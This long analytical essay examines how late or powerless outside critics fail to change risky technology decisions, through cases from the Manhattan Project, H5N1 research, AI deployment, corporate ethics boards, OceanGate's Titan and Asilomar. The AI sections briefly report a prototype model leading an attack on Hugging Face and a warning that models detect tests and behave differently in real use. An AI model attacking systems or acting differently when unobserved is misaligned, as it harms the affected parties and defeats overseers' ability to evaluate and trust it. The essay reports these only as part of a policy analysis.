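Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the American atomic bomb project, criticised plans for the bomb. They were insiders, with access that no outside critic could have had. A committee under the physicist James Franck finished its report on 11 June 1945, eight weeks before the attack on Hiroshima. It warned that secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. The committee wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb first,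 in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations.

Leo Szilard, a member of the committee, then organised a petition to President Truman. In the final version, dated 17 July, the day after the first test explosion, he and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms.

Neither document changed the decision. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, had already recommended using it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, reported on 16 June that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, kept Szilard's petition until 1 August. Truman was abroad and apparently never saw it.

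The first premise of the dilemma fits this case poorly. The Franck committee predicted an arms race before the bomb had been tested, and the Soviet Union exploded its own in 1949. The second premise needs a different explanation from the usual one, because no suburb or industry depended on dropping the bomb and Truman could have stopped the attack with a single order. The scientists lacked authority more than they lacked time. The project had cost about $2 billion, the officials in charge had made up their minds, and secrecy prevented the scientists from appealing to anyone else.

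Even an earlier warning failed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt, and urged them to approach the Soviet Union about international control of the bomb before it was ready. They rejected the idea and agreed that someone should make sure Bohr was not leaking secrets. Scientists had more success after the war, when they could speak publicly. They campaigned against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian commission instead.

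The Chicago scientists understood the weapon but knew little about the military situation in Japan. Arthur Compton, the physicist who forwarded the Franck Report to Washington, objected that it did not consider the lives that a quick end to the war might save. The scientists also disagreed among themselves. In a July poll of 150 of them, 46% favoured a "military demonstration" in Japan, which could include an attack on a city, followed by another chance to surrender. Another 26% wanted a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, and 15% wanted whatever military use would be most effective.

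### The bird flu experiments

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The teams wanted to learn which mutations might change that. The US National Institutes of Health funded both projects.

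The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, examined the work only when the teams were ready to publish. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions but leave out the methods. By then the viruses existed, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta. The board could no longer influence whether the experiments took place or how safely the laboratories ran them. Its recommendation was not binding, but the journals delayed publication during the debate.

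In March 2012 the board reconsidered, after the authors had revised their papers and added information about the risks and benefits. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 in favour of Fouchier's. Officials had also found no practical way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

People could have seen the danger before the results came in. In a 2004 report, a committee of the US National Academies had listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review in advance, including making a pathogen more transmissible. Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge thought people could avoid big mistakes by learning from similar decisions, even when they knew little about the particular technology. The US government had the relevant knowledge in 2004 but did not apply it when deciding to fund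 an experiment.

The review came too late for these two experiments but not for later ones. Flu researchers paused similar work for a year from January 2012. That March, the US government began requiring its agencies to look for such risks in the research they funded. In 2014 it suspended funding for some experiments that could make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. In 2017 it replaced the suspension with a review before funding. A broader policy followed in 2024.

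American policy on dangerous gain-of-function research in 2026 rests on an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025. This research makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible in ways that could seriously affect society. The order ended federal funding for it in China and other countries of concern, and suspended federal funding for it at home until a new policy was ready. The White House science office had 120 days to replace the 2024 policy and missed the deadline. The government can now intervene before an experiment starts, when it has the most leverage, but a general suspension does not require anyone to separate valuable experiments from reckless ones. Because the government acts mainly through federal funding, it also has less control over privately funded laboratories.

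### The case for iterative deployment

Supporters of iterative deployment accept that nobody can predict a technology's effects well, but deny that the technology must become expensive to change. They would release a modest version first, and a more powerful one only after correcting the first version's problems.

Experience supports the argument for gradual release that developers struggle to predict misuse in advance. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that it had worried most about people using its language models for political disinformation, but the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. Months of further internal discussion might never have identified these uses. Gradual release also gives schools, employers and legislators time to adjust, whereas a company that develops models in secret for years before releasing them forces everyone to adjust at once.

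The strongest argument for relying on late outside criticism is that a company can change software on its own computers for every user at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Such a product could remain almost as easy to change long after release, while people learned more about it, so late criticism could still be useful.

This is close to Collingridge's advice, but he also wanted small units and low fixed costs, while frontier AI developers depend on enormous spending and specialised data centres. A company that can withdraw a model overnight will find it harder to leave the business that has to pay for those data centres. Collingridge also wanted the affected groups to hold vetoes, but in iterative deployment as AI companies practise it, the company decides which errors to correct, even though the public experiences them.

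Users can become attached to a product too, which can make withdrawing it commercially costly even when it is technically easy. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days.

### Robinson's objection

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and helped draft its framework for severe risks, thinks trial and error has become too dangerous. His resignation essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, appeared in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. In it he wrote that "the time for trial and error is over", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

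Bot Mutiny quotes the former OpenAI employee's main argument, that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow in scale as AI systems become more capable. His chief example was the break-in at Hugging Face. He did not blame individuals. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him describing his former colleagues as smart, hardworking people who try to make good choices.

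Trial and error can still be a good method when failures grow more damaging, if they also become rarer fast enough. Suppose a company's first model causes 100 failures that cost $1 million each. If every new version halves the number of failures but triples the damage from each, the total cost rises from $100 million to about $760 million by the sixth version. If the damage from each failure instead grows by 50% per version, the total falls by a quarter each time. Robinson gave examples of serious failures but not these rates, which probably nobody knows. His argument is strongest for failures that a company could not recover from, because it would have no later trial in which to apply the lesson.

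Robinson's alternative is to run AI companies like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with redundant safeguards and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he added (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He also thought companies would need stronger outside incentives, since he and his colleagues had been too busy with launches to consider big changes.

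The comparison is useful, though aviation and nuclear power also learned much of what they know from accidents. The Three Mile Island accident led American nuclear companies to inspect one another's plants, and aviation's reporting system followed a crash. These industries still use trial and error, but they add layers of protection so that most errors are survivable.

Robinson also warned that models are getting better at detecting tests and may behave differently in real use, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. If they do, his remedy would be harder to carry out, because a longer review before release would reveal less than it seems to and companies would have more need to learn from use. Layered safeguards would still help, because they can limit the damage from faults that testers missed.

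OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. He also promised stronger security in research and testing, more work with outside evaluators, and monitoring that detects worrying behaviour earlier in training. Constantin reports that OpenAI did hold a model back in the same week, when it shelved the launch of Astra, which had failed the company's own safety tests.

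However, cancelling a launch would not have prevented the incident Robinson emphasised. An unreleased prototype led the attack on Hugging Face, so the public suffered the failure before the company had deployed anything. OpenAI's promises about research security and earlier monitoring address his concern more directly than its record on launches does, but it will take time to judge them. They also leave OpenAI to decide what it can safely manage.

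Robinson is a less obvious authority on the technology than on the company. Japan Today's headline calls him an engineer, but Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* notes that he was neither a programmer nor a data scientist. The same post says that he joined in 2023 sceptical of both the industry's grand promises and warnings of catastrophe, and that he now cannot rule out the catastrophic risks. This change of view makes him harder to dismiss as someone who arrived with his mind made up, although three years among people who take such risks seriously may have influenced him.

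### Releases that cannot be withdrawn

Iterative deployment is much easier to defend for a chatbot on a company's own computers than for a model whose weights the company publishes. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone with them and suitable hardware can run the model. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people delete the old one. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Even limited sharing may be irreversible. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online.

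The published methods of the H5N1 experiments have the same property, since readers would still know them even if a journal retracted them. Mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, could be worse because it might reproduce (see "Critics involved from the start").

Publishing a model's weights lets outside critics study it for as long as they like without the developer's permission. This gives them better access and more independence than most hired evaluators have. But once the weights are public, the developer can no longer act on what critics find in that model. Critics can still influence the next model, and they may help other people defend themselves against the current one.

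Developers have longer to change their plans if they delay steps they cannot reverse. In 2019 OpenAI published the weights of its language model GPT-2 in four stages, from the smallest version in February to the largest in November, and looked for misuse between stages. It could still have withheld the largest version after publishing the smaller ones, which it could not recall. A developer could also offer a model through its own website for several months before deciding whether to publish the weights.

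Suppose that waiting six months to publish a model's weights would cost a developer $200 million, and that there is a 5% chance of discovering a danger in that time that would make publication a $10 billion mistake. If the developer would keep the weights private after such a discovery, waiting prevents an expected loss of $500 million and is clearly worthwhile for society. But a developer that would bear only a tenth of the loss counts only $50 million of that saving, which is less than the cost of waiting, so it publishes at once.

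## Outside advisers consulted late or without power

Companies sometimes ask ethicists, doctors or engineers about a risky step and then go ahead against their advice. Critics tend to complain that the company should have asked sooner. They are often right, but asking sooner does not help if managers would have ignored the advice then too.

### Late advice and powerless advice

A company can consult outsiders too late in three ways. If it asks after its engineers have fixed the design, advisers can propose warnings or limits on use but probably not a different product. If it asks after a public announcement, accepting the advice means breaking a promise to customers or investors, even if the engineers have built nothing yet. If it asks after the product has hurt someone, the advice can protect only future users.

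A different fault is to show advisers the plans in time but leave managers free to ignore their advice.

Suppose a company would lose $100 million if its product failed badly. Changing the plan costs $1 million while the product exists only on paper, $5 million after engineers finalize the design, and $20 million after the company announces it. If advisers convince the managers that the chance of failure is 10%, the expected loss is $10 million, so the managers will change the plan before the announcement but not after it. If the managers listen to the advice and still put the chance at 0.5%, their expected loss is only $500,000, and they will go ahead no matter when the advisers speak.

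Consulting outside advisers earlier helps with one half of the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology becomes harder to change as it develops. It helps much less when managers remain unpersuaded, because stopping them takes someone with authority over the project.

### Ethics washing

Ethics washing is the use of ethical language, codes or advisers to make an organisation look responsible or to avoid regulation, without letting them affect its decisions. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger helped popularise the term in 2019. He had served on a European Commission expert group on AI and complained that it had watered down the "red lines" he had helped draft.

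A company may consider its advisers' recommendation seriously and still reject it, so a rejection alone doesn't show that the consultation was a formality. Internal documents showing that managers set up the board for publicity, or made the decision before asking it, would be better evidence. It would also count against a company if it advertised its advisers while hiding relevant plans from them, suppressed their critical reports, or told legislators that the board made regulation unnecessary.

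Sincere but weak consultation leaves different evidence from consultation done for show. The advisers see unfinished plans and can publish their disagreements, and at least once the company gives up something valuable because of what they said. But the company keeps the final decision, and it may stop listening when more money or the chief executive's favourite project is at stake. A board that began sincerely may later be kept mainly for show.

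Google dissolved its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 4 April 2019, before it had met, so its effectiveness cannot be judged. The company had announced the council's eight members on 26 March, nine months after publishing its principles for AI, and had planned four meetings that year. More than 2,000 employees then signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration.

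Critics had already called the council "ethics washing", and four meetings a year would have been very little for a company with so many AI projects. However, the closure does not show whether Google wanted advice or only good publicity, since it might have closed the council after the scandal in either case. Google might have saved the council by asking its own staff about the members before naming them, but it is unknown whether the council would then have influenced any product.

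### Axon's armed drones

Axon makes the Taser, an electric stun weapon, and body cameras for the police. In 2018 it set up an AI Ethics Board of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The board had more influence than most outside advisers. In 2019 Axon announced that it would not put face recognition on its body cameras, as the board had advised. It also withdrew software for collecting data from social media after the board objected, according to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022).

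Axon first described an armed drone to its AI Ethics Board more than a year before the dispute that ended the board. Police would use the drone to disarm someone from a distance when an officer might otherwise shoot. According to Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the board voted 8–4 in spring 2022 against even a limited pilot. The members knew Axon might run the pilot anyway, so they also specified the controls it would need, and they had begun to write a public report.

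On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) reports that the drones would sit in school ceilings until a teacher pressed a panic button and a trained pilot took control remotely. The system also depended on live surveillance, which the board had warned against for years and the police version had not included.

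Some members learned of Axon's plan in time to plead with the company to hold back, but too late to review it. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the board, said its operating principles required Axon to consult it first. On 6 June nine of the 12 members resigned. If all 12 took part in the earlier vote, at least one of the nine had supported the police pilot, so the resignations were not only about whether armed drones are a good idea. One of the nine was Miles Brundage, who later led the proposal for auditing AI companies.

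Smith replied that he had meant to start a public conversation and regretted that the members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. He told the Associated Press he had been "catastrophically disappointed" that police at Uvalde waited more than an hour to confront the gunman. Friedman answered, in MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, that no emergency justified skipping the board, because even by Axon's own best estimate nothing would be ready for a couple of years.

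Friedman's argument is stronger, since a few weeks of consultation would hardly have delayed a product that was years away. But Smith was right that the public could now judge the idea before Axon had built anything, which is unusually early. The board had discussed its own version of the drone for more than a year and had not yet published its report.

Axon announced a pause at almost the same time as the resignations, apparently because of the walkout and the wider outcry. The board's earlier vote had not stopped the company. Members can use resignation as leverage only once, however, and they lose their access when they do. In January 2023 the former members published a report that Axon had not asked for. They recommended, among other things, that a human should always make the decision to fire and that local lawmakers should have to approve any armed drones.

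The board's early record looks like sincere consultation, because Axon showed it unfinished products and dropped some of them. Axon's later record looks worse. In September 2022 the company introduced a new council, led by an Axon executive, to advise on a limited number of products a year. A year later, The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* found neither public reports from the new council nor its operating principles on Axon's website. The old board's reports also appeared to be gone. Without internal documents, it is impossible to tell whether Axon wanted less criticism or just less public criticism.

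Axon also remained interested in drones. It bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, in July 2023 and Dedrone, which makes drone-detection systems, in 2024. As of September 2023, it was not selling an armed drone but was still exploring the idea. Axon estimated that officers could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but it did not share the analysis when The Markup asked. An independent board with access to the company could have checked that figure.

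The decision on face recognition did not last either. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare people's faces with a watch list of about 7,000 names. Smith described the trial as early-stage field research, not a product launch. Axon had followed the board's advice for six years, but it was not obliged to consult the people who gave that advice before changing course.

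If Axon had consulted the board about the school plan before announcing it, the members would almost certainly have objected, because most of them had just rejected a milder version. Smith might well have gone ahead anyway, because he had promoted drones in schools since his 2019 book. But the company would have avoided a public breach with its advisers and might have kept them. The members had stayed when Axon rejected their advice in the past, and one of their main complaints this time was that the company had not asked for it. Avoiding the breach could also have made a pause less likely.

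### OpenAI's well-being council

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI introduced a council of outside experts, mostly psychologists and other researchers, to advise it on how ChatGPT affects people's emotions and mental health. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says of the council's authority, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

Some members had already advised the company informally earlier that year, helping it decide which parental controls to build first and how to word the message a parent receives when a teenager seems to be in distress. OpenAI credits them with making those messages more caring. This advice came early and had an effect, but it concerned how to build a feature the company already wanted.

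Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, with a release planned for December. The post surprised OpenAI's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a report in the *Wall Street Journal*. The council had held its first in-person session only the week before. Poor coordination is a likelier explanation for the timing than that the council was just for show, as the timing made it appear, because a company planning a publicity exercise would hardly have chosen to overshadow it the same day.

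OpenAI briefed the council on ChatGPT's adult mode in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way to use the feature. One member, referring to people who had killed themselves after growing attached to ChatGPT, said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder calls this a vote, while Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes a unanimous warning. Neither a vote nor a warning would have bound OpenAI, which had already told the members it planned to go ahead.

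The concern about minors applied whatever one thought of erotica. At one stage, OpenAI's age-estimation system reportedly misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week, so that error rate across all of them would have given about 12 million minors access to erotica. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. Both may be true, but an ordinary error rate can still be unacceptable for a product with so many young users.

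The feature missed its December date. In early March OpenAI postponed it again, saying that other work mattered to more users but that the feature was still coming. On 26 March the company put it on hold indefinitely. According to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), OpenAI wanted to study the long-term effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the project still had no launch date.

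The council's main objection closely matches OpenAI's wish to study emotional attachment, which suggests that the advice had some effect. But OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to stop. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that the company wanted to concentrate on its core productivity tools, and that it had trouble training models to write erotica while excluding illegal material. In the same week it shut down Sora, its video generator. Sriram, writing for Reuters, mentions concerns among employees and investors but not the council, while The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) includes the advisers. The council's opposition alone did not stop OpenAI in January, but it may have strengthened the case of people inside the company who had more influence over the decision.

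The council members objected after OpenAI had announced the feature but before it had released anything, so their advice could still protect users. Had the company asked them before October, it might have avoided a public promise and several months of work. It is less clear that they would have persuaded it to drop the feature. Managers may find it easier to drop an idea before it is public, and Altman's post had already made this one public. However, the feature reportedly appealed to the company as a source of growth and revenue, which would have been just as tempting in September.

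### OceanGate and the Titan submersible

The OceanGate case shows more clearly than the others that outside advice can fail even when it comes early, if the advisers have no power. Outsiders warned the company years before the disaster, and it took no notice. OceanGate, based in Everett, Washington, took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible called Titan, whose carbon-fibre hull was glued to titanium ends. On 18 June 2023 Titan imploded at a depth of about 3,350 metres, killing all five people on board, including the pilot, OceanGate's chief executive Stockton Rush.

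The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) called the deaths preventable and said the primary cause was the company's failure to follow established engineering practice. The National Transportation Safety Board's separate report, *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), also found the engineering process inadequate. The Coast Guard's investigators traced a long series of warnings.

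| Date | Who warned OceanGate | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A University of Washington laboratory working on the project | Parts of the thrusters' controls used unproven materials | Dismissed the concern, and the laboratory withdrew |
| January 2018 | The director of marine operations | 26 components needed attention before any further trials | Fired him five days later |
| March 2018 | Submersible specialists | An outside body should review and witness the tests | Rush disagreed |
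| April 2019 | A submersible owner who had been on a test dive | Loud cracking suggested a defect in one part of the hull | Planned up to five more dives |
| Spring 2019 | The director of engineering | The hull was not fit to dive to the *Titanic* | Ran more tests, cancelled the expedition and later fired him |

The specialists wanted OceanGate to use a classification society, an independent organisation that checks a vessel's design, materials and construction against published rules. They warned in a letter dated 27 March that the company's "experimental" approach could have consequences ranging from minor to catastrophic (Marine Technology Society, 2018). They also complained that OceanGate advertised Titan as meeting the standards of DNV, one such society, but apparently did not intend to follow its rules. At a minimum, they asked for a prototype testing programme that DNV or its American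 counterpart would review and witness.

According to the Coast Guard, more than 20 professionals signed the letter, but the Marine Technology Society (2023) says that its submarine committee never signed or formally sent it, although a member shared a draft with OceanGate. Rush still knew about the letter, since he discussed it by telephone with Will Kohnen, the committee's chairman. Kohnen told Reuters, in an interview carried by ThePrint, that they "agreed to disagree."

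Kohnen complained about the lack of certification, not any particular flaw, and nobody who signed the letter predicted how the hull would fail. The letter was therefore less prophetic than it looks in hindsight. The specialists were asking for a routine precaution, which did not require a prediction. According to Kohnen, quoted by Marine Technology News, about ten submersibles in the world could reach the depth of the *Titanic*, and Titan was the only one without certification.

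OceanGate had argued publicly that certification holds back innovation. Patrick Lahey, whose company Triton Submarines builds certified submersibles, told Congress the opposite. In *Statement of Patrick Lahey*, Lahey (2023) credited Triton's work with DNV for the success of a radical submersible design. He has a commercial interest in certification, but his submersible is still a good counterexample.

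The specialists wrote too late to influence OceanGate's existing hull, which the company had finished assembling that January. That hull cracked in 2019 without ever reaching the *Titanic*, and OceanGate commissioned a replacement, which later imploded and killed Rush. He therefore had the specialists' advice, and new evidence that they had been right to worry, while he could still choose how to design and test the replacement.

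OceanGate had consulted outside experts even earlier, while the submersible was still a concept. Boeing carried out a preliminary feasibility study for the carbon-fibre hull, then declined to continue after OceanGate did not follow its recommendations. A Boeing engineer thought Boeing's fees were also too high for OceanGate, and the Coast Guard agreed.

### The dismissed director

Michigan Public (2025) identifies the director of marine operations, whom the Coast Guard does not name, as David Lochridge. He gave Rush his inspection report on 18 January 2018, and they met the next day with three other staff for about two hours. Lochridge argued for more hull tests. The company dismissed him by letter four days after the meeting, saying that he and Rush had reached an impasse over this.

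Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American agency that handles retaliation claims under the whistleblower law for seamen. OceanGate responded by suing him, partly for sharing confidential information with the agency. OSHA's investigator had a large backlog and never started work on the case. He emailed a Coast Guard official about it, but the message did not arrive. Lochridge withdrew the complaint after ten months, citing the emotional toll of the legal battle.

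The Coast Guard concluded that prompt action by the two agencies might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or give up its *Titanic* expeditions. This finding is more credible because the Coast Guard was partly criticising itself. It is the strongest argument that timing mattered in the OceanGate case, but the regulators were responsible for the delay. Lochridge had raised the alarm before anyone had dived in Titan.

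Regulators might still have struggled to stop the dives. The company never registered Titan with any country, and it called its paying passengers "mission specialists" to present them as crew. The Coast Guard named the lack of effective regulation for new kinds of submersible as a contributing cause. Its press release, *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025), mentions 17 safety recommendations.

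### The refusal that stopped an expedition

One warning did keep Titan away from the *Titanic*. In spring 2019 OceanGate's director of engineering saw signs that the hull was flexing too much and refused Rush's request to approve that summer's expedition. He testified that this forced Rush to schedule more test dives. During a check before one of them, on 29 May, a pilot found a crack in the hull that turned out to be about four feet long. The expedition did not go ahead, but OceanGate told its customers that the problem was the support ship.

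The director was an unlikely dissenter. According to the Coast Guard, Lochridge had often raised concerns with him before 2018 and had been met with hostility. As an employee, the director was also much less independent than the specialists who wrote the letter, but unlike them, he could block the dive by withholding his approval. He soon lost that power when Rush dismissed him. The director testified that Rush said someone had to take the blame for the hull and that it would not be Rush.

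The replacement hull also showed warning signs in 2022, when OceanGate's sensors recorded loud noises and changes in how it behaved under pressure. The Coast Guard concluded that this data was enough to reveal serious structural damage, but that staff had missed, misunderstood or ignored it. The company's last director of engineering left in early 2023 because he thought it was compromising safety too much. Rush left the post empty for that year's dives, so no director of engineering could refuse to approve them.

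Exposing Rush to more of the harm from an accident would probably not have changed his decision, since he was already risking his own life. The Coast Guard blamed his overconfidence as well as the company's money troubles. He resembled the sincere optimist in the stopping-time illustration. Consulting outside advisers earlier, without giving them power over the decision, would have given such a person another warning to reject. Compulsory certification might have stopped him if somebody had enforced it and he had been unable to fire the inspector.

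## Critics involved from the start

Axon's advisers and OceanGate's critics were reacting to a particular product. Research funders can involve critics much earlier, before anyone has a product to defend, and have tried three main ways of doing this. In upstream engagement, members of the public discuss a field of research before funders set its priorities. Funders can also pay for ethics research alongside the science, or place a social scientist or ethicist in a laboratory during the work. All three should increase what critics know early on, but none automatically gives them any power. In the timing illustration, increasing critics' early knowledge roughly tripled the value of early criticism.

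### Asking the public first

Interest in upstream engagement grew in Britain after *GM Nation?*, a government-sponsored public debate on genetically modified crops in 2003. People held more than 600 local meetings and returned about 37,000 questionnaires, most of them hostile to the crops. By then companies had developed the crops and wanted permission to sell them. James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis argued in *See-through Science* (2004) that such debates should take place while scientists and funders are still choosing what to study. They wanted the public to discuss who needs a technology and who will control it, as well as whether it is safe.

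In practice, an organiser usually recruits a few dozen people, gives them time to question scientists, and reports their views to a funder. In 2008 Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council did this before deciding which medical uses of nanotechnology to support. Participants liked the idea of preventing disease or catching it early, but were wary of devices that would diagnose and treat a patient without a doctor. Their views influenced what the council funded because it had a decision to make and held the discussions beforehand.

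Many public dialogues aren't tied to a decision, so it is hard to tell whether anybody acted on them. Participants also have to judge a technology that doesn't exist yet, so their answers may depend heavily on how the organiser describes it.

### Asilomar

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a doctoral student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene, and he demanded that Berg stop the work. Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz gave up the experiment, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025). Pollack had no authority over the laboratory, but he succeeded because he spoke before the experiment and Mertz took him seriously.

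Two years later other researchers, including one of Berg's students, cloned animal DNA in bacteria. Berg and several colleagues then asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. This voluntary pause began in July 1974 and lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, the following February. The conference drew 150 scientists, some lawyers and 16 journalists, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The participants agreed, though not unanimously, that research could resume under strict rules. Scientists would plan containment into each experiment and match it to the estimated risk, using four levels of physical containment.

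The lawyers may have had a disproportionate influence on the result. Luis Campos, a historian of science, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) that the meeting began setting guidelines only after the lawyers mentioned liability for leaks. In the summer of 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules based on the scientists' recommendations and made compliance a condition of its funding.

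South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that the organisers kept biological warfare and the genetic modification of people off the agenda. They excluded biological warfare on the grounds that a 1972 treaty already covered it, although the Soviet Union was proposing secret weapons work with the same techniques. Commercial interests were already present, since Stanford had filed for a patent on the basic methods three months before the meeting, and Berg knew about it.

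The historian Susan Wright thinks these exclusions were deliberate. In an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, she argues that the meeting was meant to support an earlier decision to let NIH develop voluntary controls, so the organisers had to avoid military, industrial and medical applications. A more innocent explanation is that the scientists could barely agree on containment in four days and would not have settled germ warfare as well. The rules that followed dealt mainly with laboratory accidents, the subject the meeting had discussed.

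Those rules soon came under commercial pressure. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, broke them by using a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. Yi concludes that the races after Asilomar provide little evidence of effective regulation. However, no known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA, and NIH relaxed the rules within a few years as researchers gained experience. Critics disagree about whether this shows that the caution worked or the original fears were exaggerated, and the record is consistent with either view.

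Ordinary citizens had more influence in Cambridge, Massachusetts. When Harvard planned a high-containment laboratory in 1976, the city council called for a halt and appointed a review board of local residents, chaired by a man who sold heating oil. The board heard evidence for months, then approved the research with some safeguards beyond NIH's. It reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists, which suggests that lay people can follow a technical dispute if they have enough time. The council then wrote the board's recommendations into local law.

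### The genome project's ethics programme

James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, took charge of NIH's part of the Human Genome Project in 1988 and promised to spend some of its money on ethical, legal and social questions. The share began at about 3% of NIH's genome budget and rose to 5%, which Congress made the legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, the project's other American sponsor, set aside about 3%. No government had ever paid for so much research on the ethics of a new technology.

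Some of this research was practical. In 1991, two years after scientists found the gene for cystic fibrosis, the programme helped start trials of how to offer people a test for it and explain the results. Members of its working group also helped draft proposals in 1995 to stop health insurers from using genetic information against their customers. Congress passed some protections in 1996 and a much broader law, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, in 2008. The 2008 law covers health insurance and employment but not life insurance. Patient groups and others lobbied for it, so it is unclear how much the programme contributed.

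Critics, including a congressional committee in 1992, complained that the programme had no way to influence decisions. The committee called for an independent body to turn the research into policy. Most of the money went to universities and other institutions as grants, which reviewers awarded mostly on scholarly merit, and no official had to respond to the findings. The working group was supposed to link the research to decisions, but it relied on the agencies it advised for staff and money. Its chair, the lawyer Lori Andrews, resigned in 1996, and the agencies dissolved it the following year. Andrews later wrote that Watson had told her he wanted a group that would talk and never get anything done. If he meant it, the programme's weakness was partly intentional, but this is one critic's recollection, and Watson liked to provoke people.

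The money did create a generation of specialists in genetics and ethics. A funder who also wanted them to influence the science could have required the project's managers to respond in writing to the specialists' findings, at almost no cost.

### Ethicists in the laboratory

Erik Fisher, a science policy researcher at Arizona State University, tried to influence research through the daily decisions researchers make. In his method, a social scientist joins a laboratory for several weeks or months, attends its meetings and regularly talks to individual researchers about a choice they are making. The social scientist asks what the opportunity or problem is, what considerations matter, what the alternatives are and what might result from each. For instance, if a researcher choosing a solvent mentions only price and purity, the social scientist could ask who will dispose of the solvent and whether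 a less toxic one would work.

Fisher developed the method over nearly three years in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. From 2009 his Socio-Technical Integration Research project sent ten doctoral students into 20 laboratories in North America, Europe and Asia, typically for 12 weeks each. The students reported that researchers became more aware of the social side of their decisions and sometimes changed them. In the Colorado laboratory, a researcher tried a different catalyst for growing carbon nanotubes. Other changes involved safety practices, waste disposal and the design of experiments. Many of the scientists found the visits useful, which matters because laboratories can easily end them.

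It is harder to tell how much the visitors caused. They usually recorded the effects of their own work. The laboratories had also agreed to take part, so their researchers were probably more open to change than most. Laboratories also change their procedures without visitors. A laboratory that made two changes a year on average, at random times, would make at least one in about 37% of 12-week periods. A fair test would assign visitors at random and have someone else judge the changes. Even then, a safer catalyst is only indirect evidence that the final technology will do less harm, and asking Fisher's questions does not put pressure on anyone to abandon a project.

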